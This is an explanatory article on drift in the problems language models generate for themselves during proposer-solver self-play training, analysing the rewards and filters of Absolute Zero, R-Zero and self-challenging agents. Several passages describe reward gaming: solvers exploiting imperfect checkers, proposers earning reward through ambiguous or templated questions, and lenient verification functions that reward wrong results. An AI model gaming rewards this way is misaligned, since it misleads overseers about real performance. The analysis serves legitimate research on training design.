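# Drift in the problems language models set themselves during self-play training

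## What is proposer-solver self-play, and what does it mean for its problems to drift?

Proposer-solver self-play trains language models on problems that a language model has written. The proposer writes a problem, the solver attempts it, and the solver's results shape what the proposer learns to write next. One network can play both roles under different instructions, or two copies of the same starting model can take one role each. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model this way on puzzles about short Python programs. The same year saw R-Zero, which poses mathematics questions, and self-challenging agents, which pose tasks for software tools.

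Self-play is attractive because it supplies new problems to train on. Experts need time to write good questions with known answers, and Zhao and colleagues doubted that people could keep producing enough of them as models improve. The drawback is that no person decides what the model will study, because the mix of problems changes as the model changes. Drift is this change in the mix, whether helpful or harmful.

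### Learning from answers a program can check

Proposer-solver self-play builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In RLVR, the model makes several attempts at a question with a known answer. A fixed checking function gives each correct attempt a set reward and the rest nothing. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded attempts more probable. The function checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

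How much a correct answer should change the model's weights depends on how surprising the success was, so the algorithm needs a baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of comparable size to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less computation because it replaces that network's prediction with the average reward from several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts this average from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

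Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training makes the two correct answers considerably more likely and the six wrong ones somewhat less likely.

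If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every answer equals the average and scores zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, and the only remaining influence on training is a side term that holds the model near a reference copy. This happens often with easy questions. If the model answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time, all eight answers will get the same result in about two groups out of three. At a success rate of 50 per cent, this happens in fewer than one group in a hundred. A question's value for training therefore depends on how well the current model does on it, and the question loses that value as the model learns.

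### When the model also writes the questions

In ordinary RLVR, the questions come from a list that people assembled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with less human supervision, represents this as sampling from a fixed distribution of tasks. Self-play replaces it with a distribution that depends on the model's own parameters. When the list is fixed, researchers can rely on a rising training score to mean that the solver got better, because the questions haven't changed. When the model writes its own questions, the score can rise because they got easier, or stay flat while the solver improves a great deal.

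The problem distribution gives the probability that the current proposer produces each possible problem, after any filtering. The definition includes filtering because filtering can change the distribution even when the proposer's weights stay the same. Many systems keep a problem only if the solver's success rate on it, or the agreement among the solver's answers, falls within a chosen range, called the difficulty band. As the solver improves, a problem that passed the filter in one iteration can fail it in the next.

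When one network plays both roles, every update to the solver also changes the proposer, even if the proposer earns no reward for its questions. Zhao and colleagues ran a variant like this, in which they rewarded only solving and prompted the current model for new problems.

### Four axes of drift

Problems can change in difficulty, in variety, in subject matter and in correctness, and these can come apart.

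Variety is how many different problems the proposer writes. A thousand questions about two trains that differ only in the trains' speeds may amount to one problem. When the proposer concentrates on a narrow set like this, the drift is a diversity collapse. Subject matter is the topics and skills the problems call on. It can change without variety changing. For example, a proposer could switch from geometry to number theory and still write equally varied problems.

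Correctness covers both whether a problem is well posed and whether the answer used in training is right. If a Python interpreter runs a program to get the answer, that answer is right for the program as written. Other systems have no outside check and use the solver's majority answer as a pseudo-label, which can be wrong.

Difficulty has two meanings, which the literature does not always distinguish. Relative difficulty is how hard a problem is for the current solver, and absolute difficulty is how hard it is for a fixed reference model. The invented example below shows success rates, and its reference model is a frozen copy of the solver from iteration 1. An iteration is one round of training the proposer and then the solver.

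| Problems | Solver of iteration 1, kept frozen | Solver of iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Set A, written in iteration 1 | 40% | 70% |
| Set B, written in iteration 4 | 20% | 40% |

Set A stayed the same between the two iterations, but the solver's success rate on it rose from 40 to 70 per cent because the solver improved. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) notes that stored problems that suited an early, weaker solver may become too easy and use up training effort for little gain. Set B was harder than set A, and the frozen copy's success rate fell by half from one to the other. A researcher who logged only how each solver did on its own new problems would see 40 per cent both times and might conclude that nothing had changed.

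A frozen model is therefore one of the tools Yang and colleagues list for auditing self-generated tasks. But a weak frozen model fails every problem past a certain difficulty, so its success rate can't separate hard problems from very hard ones. Any success rate also depends on a trustworthy answer key. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that, in R-Zero's scoring, heavy disagreement among the solver's answers can mean either that a question is too hard or that it is ill posed. On such a measure, a proposer that writes more and more broken questions can appear to be writing harder and harder ones.

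Some of this drift is intended. If the proposer kept writing set A, the solver's groups would soon be unanimous, and under GRPO it would learn nothing from them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which applies self-play to mathematical optimisation problems, describes how easy problems lose their training value as the solver improves, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones. The problems' absolute difficulty therefore has to rise for them to stay equally difficult for the solver.

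No similar argument favours a loss of variety or correctness. A shift in subject matter is harder to judge. A good teacher might move towards topics on which the solver is weak, but not towards topics just because the reward is easy to collect there. A chart of topics over time is not enough to show which kind of shift has occurred.

### What "zero data" leaves in human hands

*Absolute Zero* does without a curated set of training questions and answers, but the phrase "with Zero Data" in its subtitle can be read as claiming more than that. The first version's abstract describes learning without "any external data". The NeurIPS version narrows the exclusion to "external human or distillation data", where distillation means training on another model's outputs. Even the narrower wording describes only the self-play stage, and people still supply a good deal.

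Self-play starts from a model already shaped by its pretraining text, and an experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They asked several models to write 1,000 queries each, with no examples to work from, and compared the results in a shared map of meanings. Each model's queries had their own characteristic spread across the map instead of converging on a common region. The queries also differed in variety, as measured by the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct kinds of item in a set. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 lower. These differences suggest that the starting point for drift depends on human text and on how each developer handled it. The experiment involved no self-play training, so it doesn't show where drift would go from there.

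People also write the proposer's instructions. Absolute Zero has one for each of its three kinds of puzzle, and each tells the model to produce something different from the examples it sees. People choose the checker too, which in Absolute Zero is a Python interpreter with a rule for when two values count as equal.

People also designed the filters, or validity gates. Zhao and colleagues reject programs that crash, return nothing, use certain packages such as *sys* and *shutil*, or give different outputs on two identical runs. The last rule means that problems based on programs with random behaviour can never enter training, however the proposer changes. The researchers also wrote the formula that turns the solver's success rate into the proposer's reward. They provided one seed program, a function that returns its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it.

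Yang and colleagues offer a sensible five-level scale for describing such a mixture. At the lowest level, a human judges every training example, and at the highest, tasks, rewards and model all adapt together in a loop. The scale sorts methods by what people must keep supplying during training, regardless of what they supplied beforehand. By this measure, Absolute Zero and R-Zero are curricula that evolve inside an environment people defined. People don't pick each problem, but they did decide what influences the selection, so those decisions are the natural place to look when the problems drift in an unwanted direction.

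### Ancestors, and what board games had

The idea is older than language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent invents questions for another agent that makes predictions.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a closer precursor, in which two versions of one agent, Alice and Bob, share a simulated world. Alice sets a task by acting for a while and then stopping, and Bob must either undo what Alice did or repeat it. Bob loses reward for every step it takes. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's time minus its own, with a floor at zero, so Alice gains when Bob is slow but loses reward by taking longer itself. Alice does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

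In a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks that involved one, and later two and three. This drift in difficulty is intended, although nobody planned the sequence of tasks.

The same experiments gave an early example of unintended drift. In a task with a swimming worm, the places where Alice handed over control shifted as Bob learned, but Alice kept a preferred direction, and Bob mostly learned to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues attributed this to the objective, because a learner that maximises expected reward looks for "the single hardest thing for Bob" and gains nothing from covering the range of things Bob finds hard.

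They argued that this should not matter in the end. In a small, finite world with deterministic moves, Alice could profit by proposing any route on which Bob was slow, so at equilibrium Bob must be fast on every route. But Alice has to find the neglected route first. If she learns by small adjustments to her current behaviour, she may never propose it, and then nothing corrects Bob's weakness. Language-model proposers also learn by small adjustments, and their space of possible problems is far larger.

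The best-known success of self-play is AlphaZero, which beat the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It began with random play and knew only the rules. Its training material also depended on the learner, since the latest version of the network generated each game. The paper charts the share of training games that used each of twelve popular human chess openings, which shows how the content of the games changed during training.

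In chess, however, fixed rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so correctness cannot drift. The rules also constrain difficulty. Dineen and colleagues argue that an opponent in a game cannot stay challenging without playing better, whereas nothing outside the two models verifies that a question in ordinary language is hard. The proposer can therefore earn its reward by reusing a few templates that reliably make the solver err or disagree with itself. They offer this as a hypothesis about why variety collapses. The contrast between games and language tasks is common; *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that language tasks often lack both a well-defined environment and a reliable automatic check.

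Python puzzles fall between chess and open conversation. Running a program confirms what it returns, and running the solver many times gives an estimate of how hard the puzzle is for that solver, but no rule determines whether the puzzle is worth solving. Creative writing doesn't even have a success rate, and Yu and colleagues call difficulty ill-defined there. Checkers that make mistakes cause another problem. According to *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a solver can exploit an imperfect checker, and the damage then spreads to any curriculum that depends on the solver's score. Errors in marking answers lead to poorly chosen problems in the next iteration. The paper uses formal proofs of program correctness for this reason.

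## How do Absolute Zero, R-Zero and self-challenging agents produce their problems?

In 2025, researchers used Absolute Zero, R-Zero and self-challenging agents to train models with at most 14 billion parameters. In each system, the problems that reach the solver depend on the proposer's prompt, the proposer's weights and a filter that discards some proposals. During training, Absolute Zero changes both the prompt and the weights, while R-Zero changes only the weights. In the self-challenging agents neither changes, so only the filter shapes the problems.

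### Absolute Zero: puzzles built from programs

Every Absolute Zero puzzle comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. Suppose the program doubles a number, the input is 3 and the output is 6. In a deduction puzzle, the solver is given the program and the 3 and has to predict the 6. In an abduction puzzle, it is given the program and the 6 and has to find an input that produces it. In an induction puzzle, it is given several inputs with their outputs and has to write the program.

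For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. For induction, the algorithm picks a program from an earlier deduction or abduction triplet, and the proposer adds new inputs (ten in a published example) and a message to the solver. The solver sees the message and half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also work on the other half. Zhao and colleagues hide that half to discourage programs that merely list the answers shown.

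The message can make an induction puzzle much easier or harder, and the filter doesn't restrict its content. In one published example, the message is only an instruction to work out the rule. In another, it describes the whole procedure: sort the list, multiply the element at position i by n − i, where n is the length of the list, and add up the results. With that message, a solver that can follow instructions hardly needs the examples.

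Absolute Zero keeps a buffer of past puzzles for each of the three types. Before training, the starting model writes triplets until it has 256 valid ones. Its first prompt contains only the seed program, which a person chose and which returns its input unchanged. The deduction and abduction buffers both begin with this set of triplets, and the model then writes 256 induction puzzles based on the same programs. Nearly everything in the initial buffers therefore reflects the starting model's habits.

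During training, each request for a deduction or abduction puzzle includes six triplets drawn at random from the matching buffer, with an instruction to write something different. Every valid new triplet joins the buffer, even if it earned no reward, so the examples can include puzzles that were far too easy or that the solver never solved. The reward affects future examples only indirectly, by changing the weights of the model that writes them.

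Every stored triplet is equally likely to be selected, so the early ones lose influence as the buffer grows. The proposer writes up to 64 deduction puzzles per training step. If it wrote 64 valid ones at every step, the deduction buffer would hold 6,656 triplets after 100 steps, and the original 256 would make up about 4 per cent of them.

The validity check rejects programs that crash or give inconsistent outputs. It also forbids Python's modules for dates, calendars and hashing, so it excludes some subjects as well as unsafe code.

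None of the gate's checks compares a program with the proposer's plan for it. In a published abduction example, the reasoning trace describes a puzzle that needs "deep algorithmic reasoning" to rebuild a matrix from a jumbled list. The program that follows uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items gives the published output, and the solver could answer with 20 zeros. The program is valid and its output is correct, but the puzzle is much easier than the trace suggests.

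**The rewards.** Ideally, Zhao and colleagues want the proposer's reward to reflect how much the model would improve by training on a puzzle. Absolute Zero doesn't measure that improvement. It uses the solver's current success rate as a stand-in. The model attempts each new puzzle eight times, and if p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

- 0, if p = 0 or p = 1
- 1 − p, otherwise

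A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore earns the proposer 0.75. A proposal that fails the validity check earns −1. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. These rewards are grounded, meaning that something outside the model, here the Python interpreter, checks the answers.

To turn these rewards into training signals, Absolute Zero compares each one with the average reward for all answers in the batch that have the same puzzle type and role, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards for other answers to the same question. There are three puzzle types and two roles, so Absolute Zero uses six averages. The formula is otherwise the same as GRPO's.

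Under GRPO, a puzzle that the solver always gets right adds nothing to the solver's training signal. Absolute Zero instead trains on one answer per puzzle, and a correct answer scores above the average whenever some other answers to puzzles of that type are wrong. An easy puzzle can therefore keep changing the solver's weights even though the proposer received no reward for writing it.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' published abduction puzzles, the proposer wrote a program that takes a list of numbers and a target. The program computes the list's running totals, looks for two that differ by the target and returns the earlier one. Python ran the program on the proposer's input and got 1, the output that completed the triplet.

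The solver then received the program and its output, 1, but not the input. It tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1 and found that no two running totals differed by 1. After several more failures, it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target, whose running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The third total exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns the second, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the solver's answer still counted because it produced the required output.

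If two of the solver's eight attempts at this puzzle had succeeded, the proposer would have earned a reward of 0.75, and a single update would have trained the model on both roles. The triplet would have stayed in the abduction buffer, where it could influence later training in three ways. It could appear among the six examples in a later prompt, and its program could become the basis of an induction puzzle. The solver could also be given the puzzle again, because the algorithm fills a batch with old puzzles when the proposer writes too few valid new ones.

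Zhao and colleagues trained several Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a Qwen model, gained 3.2. Although every puzzle was about code, the 7-billion-parameter coding model improved more in mathematics (15.2 points) than in coding (5.0).

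### R-Zero: questions scored by agreement

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) applied self-play to mathematics questions in ordinary language, which a Python interpreter can't check directly. It starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and alternates between training one and training the other.

The proposer always receives the same prompt, which contains an instruction to act as an expert who sets competition problems, a list of fields such as algebra, geometry and probability, and a request for a question that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve. The prompt includes no seed problem or past questions, so within an iteration the questions differ mainly because the model samples its words at random. Across iterations, the proposer's questions can change only through its weights.

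The prompt does control the broad subject. When Huang and colleagues removed the restriction to mathematics in a separate experiment, the model produced a mix of questions, including some on logic and common sense.

**Training the proposer.** Each iteration begins with five training steps for the proposer, during which the solver stays frozen. The solver answers each new question ten times. R-Zero takes the most common answer and calculates p, the fraction of the ten answers that match it. The question's uncertainty score is:

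uncertainty = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The score is 1 when five of the ten answers match and 0 when all ten do. This is a self-consistency reward, because it depends only on how much the solver's answers agree with one another. Huang and colleagues call p the solver's accuracy, but ten identical wrong answers would give a p of 1. The lowest possible p is 0.1, when all ten answers differ and the "most common" one has a single vote, which gives an uncertainty score of 0.2.

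R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition. It compares the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and groups similar questions into clusters. The penalty for a question is its cluster's share of the batch, so the full reward is:

reward = max(0, uncertainty − cluster size ÷ batch size)

If four of the ten answers match, the uncertainty score is 0.8. If the question also belongs to a cluster that makes up a quarter of the batch, the reward falls to 0.55. A question without the required formatting tags receives a reward of 0.

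The penalty covers only one batch at a time, so if a proposer wrote the same varied batch at every step, the penalty would not increase. BLEU also compares wording, so two questions that need the same mathematics can go unpenalized if they share few phrases. Absolute Zero includes past puzzles in its prompt with an instruction to differ from them, but its reward has no term for repetition.

After training the proposer for five steps, R-Zero freezes it and has it write 8,000 candidate questions for the solver. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The proposer is also prompted to give a final answer to each question, but the published algorithm doesn't use that answer as the label.

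R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. The upper limit removes questions that the solver answers too consistently, which are probably too easy. Huang and colleagues also treat the lower limit as a rough quality check, since scattered answers often mean a question is ambiguous or its pseudo-label is unreliable. A badly posed question can still pass if half of the solver's answers happen to agree.

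The repetition penalty is not applied at this stage, and the algorithm does not remove near-duplicates from the 8,000 candidates. The penalty can reduce repetition in the solver's training set only through its earlier effect on the proposer, which was trained to generate less repetitive problems.

The solver then trains for 15 steps with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The next iteration starts with the improved solver, so a different set of questions falls within the difficulty band.

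Training also penalises each model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Absolute Zero has no such penalty, so its proposer can move further from the starting model's behaviour.

After three iterations, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three general reasoning benchmarks. These figures come from the paper's main results tables and imply gains of about 7.4 and 4.8 points, but the abstract reports gains of 6.49 and 7.54.

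These gains are hard to compare with those in *Absolute Zero*, which used other base models and a different set of benchmarks. Huang and colleagues report results for both methods on the same four base models, which is a fairer comparison. In mathematics, R-Zero did better on all four, leading by 3.5 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.0 on Qwen3-8B-Base. That is not very surprising, since its proposer writes mathematics questions and Absolute Zero's writes code puzzles. In general reasoning, R-Zero led on three of the four, but Absolute Zero scored 16.0 to R-Zero's 11.1 on OctoThinker-3B.

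### Self-challenging agents: tasks that come with their own tests

*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, in four environments: calculation tools, a small set of web pages, an online shop and an airline booking service. Tasks in these environments often have no single answer to compare with the solver's. For example, if a customer wants to return an item, success means the shop's database ends up in the right state.

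The proposer is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with fixed weights. It receives no reward, and it writes 800 tasks that the solver then trains on. The problem distribution therefore doesn't drift in the main experiments, but the system still shows how much a filter can change the mix of problems without any training of the proposer.

The proposer explores the environment before it writes a task. In the shop environment, its prompt contains a customer's ID, descriptions of the tools and a worked example of a task. It starts by calling the tools to look up the customer's details and orders. This ties the tasks to real entries in the database, and the choice of customer IDs influences which orders and products come up. In the web environment, the proposer is prompted to interact with the tools ten times before it writes anything.

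The proposer then writes a task in four parts:

- an instruction
- a verification function, which checks whether the solver has succeeded
- an example solution
- three failure cases, which are attempts that should not count as success

In one published task, a customer called Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard and get the refund through PayPal. The verification function looks up her order and checks which item the solver returned and which payment method it used. A good failure case is a near miss, such as returning the wrong item. The solver learns what the customer wants only by talking to another copy of the language model, which plays her.

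An automatic checker resets the database and runs all the code. The example solution must pass the verification function, and every failure case must fail it. If something goes wrong, the checker sends the error message back so the proposer can revise the task.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of each of the filter's requirements in the shop environment. For each version of the filter, one of them also read 50 of the solver's attempts and judged whether the reward was right.

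| What the filter requires | Share of proposals that pass | Main fault that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A verification function that runs | 47.7% | Impossible tasks, such as changes to an order that doesn't exist |
| Also an example solution that passes | 9.5% | Verification functions that accept wrong results |
| Also failure cases that fail | 5.2% | Instructions that leave out necessary information |

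The requirement for a working example solution removed many impossible tasks, but it also made false successes more common. Few proposals had overly lenient verification functions at first, but a function that accepts almost anything will also accept the example solution, so these tasks passed the filter more often than tasks with strict functions. In one such task, the customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, and the function checks only that the order is marked as modified. A solver that exchanged the wrong item would still earn the reward.

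The failure cases fixed this problem, and the reviewer found no false successes in the sample from the full filter. However, many of the remaining tasks were impossible for the solver because the instruction was incomplete. For example, an instruction might ask for the return of "one of my latest orders" without identifying the order. The proposer's example solution returns a specific order, so it works and the task passes every check, but the solver has no way to determine which order that is.

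Zhou and colleagues also used the length of the example solution as a rough measure of difficulty. With the 8-billion-parameter proposer, filtering narrowed the spread of solution lengths. With a 70-billion-parameter proposer, the spread hardly changed. They conclude that the filter removes the poor tasks that weak models write and preserves the variety of the valid ones. Alternatively, a weak model may make more mistakes in long solutions, so the filter removes more of its ambitious tasks. The comparison of lengths doesn't show which explanation is right.

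The verification function gives the solver a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the main experiments, training multiplies each attempt's contribution by this reward, so failed attempts have no effect and the solver learns to imitate its successful ones.

The self-challenging method doesn't restrict tasks to a range of difficulty, and training the solver to imitate its successful attempts favours easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues collected about 12,000 attempts at the 800 tasks, or roughly 15 per task. A task that the solver completes every time would therefore supply about 15 examples to imitate, compared with one example from a task it completes only once. R-Zero would discard the easier task if the solver's answers were that consistent.

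The average success rate across the four environments rose from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent. More than half of that improvement came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2 to 44.9 per cent. In the airline environment it rose only from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent. An earlier method, in which the same model proposed tasks without exploring first and then judged the results, averaged 12.9 per cent.

The number of different tasks mattered more than the number of attempts at each. With 200 calculation tasks, extra attempts improved the solver's results on those tasks but slightly worsened its results on separate test tasks. With 800 tasks, extra attempts steadily improved the test results as well.

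Zhou and colleagues also built a comparison set of 800 calculation tasks from handwritten examples and manually inspected the results. Training on this set worked better than training on the self-generated tasks. But they had modelled their examples on existing test tasks, so part of the gap may come from similarity to the test rather than better problems.

### The three systems compared

The systems also differ in where the test of a correct answer comes from. In Absolute Zero, people wrote the checking rules, which stay the same throughout training. In R-Zero, the answer key comes from the solver, so it changes whenever the solver does. In self-challenging agents, the proposer writes a new test for every task, and people wrote only the rules for deciding which tests to keep.

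| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-challenging agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | One program that returns its input, then 256 triplets from the starting model | None | Example tasks in the prompt, plus the environment's tools and data |
| Proposer's context | Six past triplets, or one past program for induction | The same prompt every time | Tool descriptions, example tasks and the results of its own tool calls |
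| Checker | Python interpreter | Agreement among ten solver answers | A verification function that the proposer writes |
| Filter | Program runs, avoids forbidden packages and gives the same output twice | Three to seven of ten answers match | Example solution passes and failure cases fail |
| Proposer's reward | 1 − success rate, or 0 if all or none of eight attempts succeed; −1 if invalid | Uncertainty score minus repetition penalty, with a minimum of 0 | None |
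| Solver's reward | 1 if correct, −0.5 if wrong, −1 if badly formatted | 1 if the answer matches the pseudo-label, otherwise 0 | 1 if the verification function passes, otherwise 0 |
| What can change the problems during training | Shared weights and the growing buffers | The proposer's weights, and the solver's through the difficulty band | Nothing in the main experiments |

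## Which problems does the proposer's reward favour?

Training makes a proposer more likely to write the kinds of problem that have earned it above-average rewards, so the reward formulas give some idea of where the problems will drift before anyone runs an experiment. However, the formulas only show the direction in which training pushes the proposer. How far it moves also depends on which problems it writes, because training can't reinforce a problem that never comes up.

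### The success rate that earns the most

In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts, or zero if all eight succeed or all eight fail. Because eight attempts are only a sample, the same puzzle can get a different reward each time, but its average reward can be derived.

Suppose the solver has a probability p of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and makes n independent attempts. Without the special cases, the average reward would be 1 − p. The rule for all successes changes nothing, because 1 minus a perfect success rate is already 0. The rule for all failures takes away a reward of 1 whenever every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

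expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

If q is the failure probability, 1 − p, the proposer's expected reward is q − q^n. Its slope, 1 − nq^(n−1), is zero at the peak, where q = n^(−1/(n−1)). For n = 8, q is about 0.74, so the expected reward is highest, at about 0.65, for a puzzle that the solver gets right about 26 per cent of the time.

The proposer's reward favours hard tasks over easy ones, although Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most. A task with a 10 per cent success rate earns 0.47 on average, almost as much as one with a 50 per cent rate, while one with a 90 per cent rate earns only 0.10.

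The peak also depends on how many attempts the solver makes:

| Attempts per puzzle | Success rate that earns the most | Expected reward at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 26% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 17% | 0.78 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.92 |

With more attempts, the solver will probably solve even a very hard puzzle at least once, and one success is enough to avoid a reward of zero. If researchers could measure p perfectly, the proposer would earn the most from a puzzle that the solver almost never solves. Using more computation to measure difficulty therefore pushes the proposer towards harder puzzles, which probably nobody intends. Raising the threshold for a reward would counter this. If the solver had to succeed at least twice in eight attempts, the success rate that earns the highest reward would rise from 26 to about 39 per cent.

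R-Zero's uncertainty score peaks when half of the solver's answers agree, and extra samples don't move that peak. Huang and colleagues justify this target with a theoretical result that the distance between the current solver and an ideal one is at least a constant times p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. This is only a minimum, so the solver might still learn more from problems at some other success rate. If p(1 − p) is a fair guide, Absolute Zero's peak at 26 per cent loses little, since the value there is still 76 per cent of the maximum. At the peak for 64 attempts, the value would be only 24 per cent of the maximum. The choice of target may matter less than the theory suggests. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at 50 per cent, and the solver did slightly worse.

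A reward can also look quite different from Absolute Zero's and favour the same problems. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a model to plant bugs in real software and then repair them. If a fraction s of the repair attempts succeed, the proposer earns 1 − 1.8s. A valid bug that every attempt fixes, or that none does, earns −0.8, and an invalid one earns −1. Averaging over n attempts as before gives:

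expected reward = 1.8 × [(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n] − 0.8

This is Absolute Zero's expected reward, stretched and shifted down, so for the same number of attempts it peaks in the same place. The penalty for useless bugs doesn't change which valid bug is best, but it reduces the relative penalty for an invalid one. In Absolute Zero, an invalid puzzle earns 1 point less than a valid but useless one. Here the difference is only 0.2, while a good bug can earn up to 1.8 points more than a useless one. The proposer therefore risks little by trying an ambitious bug that may be invalid.

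Some successors have no special rule for problems that the solver never solves. In *J-Zero* (2026), a third model judges the solver's answers, and the difficulty part of the proposer's reward is 1 minus the answers' average score. This part is highest for impossible problems. The reward also has terms for validity and diversity, and it relies on the validity term to exclude impossible problems.

### Agreement is not correctness

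The ideal solver in Huang and colleagues' theoretical result is the one that earns the most reward in training. In R-Zero, that solver always gives the majority answer, even when it is wrong.

A proposer might ask, "A gardener plants a tree every 10 metres along a 100-metre path. How many trees are there?" The answer is 11 if there are trees at both ends and 10 if there is a tree at only one. A solver that understands the arithmetic might give each answer half the time. If its ten answers split five and five, the question earns the maximum uncertainty score of 1. The split is often uneven by chance, so the average score is about 0.75.

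R-Zero's reward gives a well-posed question the same average score as the ambiguous one if the solver gets it right half the time and its mistakes are all different. The reward can even favour the ambiguous question. There could also be no tree at either end, which makes 9 a third possible answer. If the solver gives all three answers equally often, the average score rises to 0.87, because the most common answer usually gets between four and six of the ten votes.

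R-Zero's filter offers little protection against ambiguous questions. It keeps a question if the most common answer appears in three to seven of ten attempts. The lower limit removes questions so muddled that every attempt gives a different answer, but a question with two or three sensible readings usually passes. A question with two equally likely answers passes about 89 per cent of the time, and one with three passes about 99 per cent of the time.

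Such a question may keep earning rewards without teaching the solver anything. The majority vote selects one reading as the pseudo-label, more or less at random. If half the gardener questions get one label and half get the other, their effects on the solver roughly cancel, and its answers stay split.

However, the split may not last. A solver that chooses one reading 55 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent will produce a majority for the first about 62 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. Training on those majority answers could turn a slight preference into a consistent one. Agreement would then rise and the proposer's reward would fall, just as they would if the solver had mastered the topic, even though it had only learned to choose the same reading each time.

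All of this is derived rather than observed. Huang and colleagues found that pseudo-labels became less accurate during training, but either ambiguous questions or hard ones could have caused that.

Running a program to get the answer removes most, but not all, of this problem. Suppose four rules fit the visible half of an Absolute Zero induction puzzle, only one of them fits the hidden half, and the message to the solver doesn't help. A solver that picks one at random will be right a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that earns the proposer the most. The same applies to a deduction puzzle with only four possible outputs and a calculation too long for the solver to follow. In both cases the success rate measures luck, even though the answer key is correct.

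Comparing the two most common answers wouldn't reliably identify ambiguous questions, since a well-posed question with one tempting mistake can also produce an even split. A better safeguard uses evidence about the answer beyond the solver's unaided attempts. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, starts each question from a known answer. The question enters training only if the solver can reach that answer when given the retrieved documents. The proposer's reward is then 1 minus the solver's average success rate when it searches for the answer itself. The document check removes questions that the documents don't support, but a question could pass and still have a second defensible answer.

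Having the proposer write questions from documents doesn't necessarily change what it is rewarded for. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) compares the rewards used in several systems, including SPICE, which writes questions from a collection of texts. In SPICE, the source text supervises the solver, but the proposer is still rewarded when the solver's responses vary by a particular amount.

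### Small advantages compound

*CompassPlay* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 minus the success rate gives the same score to every problem of equal difficulty. The mix of problems still shifts, because in practice no two kinds of problem will earn exactly the same reward, and training magnifies the difference.

A small difference in reward can quickly lead a proposer to set almost only one kind of problem. In an idealised example, a proposer has only two templates, one about trains and one about water tanks, and starts by using them equally often. Train problems receive an average reward of 0.50 and tank problems 0.45. Each training step multiplies a template's probability by e raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds in favour of trains therefore grow by about 5 per cent, a factor of exp(0.05), at every step. They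 reach about 12 to 1 after 50 steps and 148 to 1 after 100, when fewer than one problem in a hundred is about tanks.

Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, and its speed depends on the learning rate. But Absolute Zero and R-Zero both divide rewards by their standard deviation, which can make a small gap larger. With eight attempts per problem, random variation would give the rewards in this example a standard deviation of about 0.18, so dividing by it would turn the gap of 0.05 into one of about 0.28.

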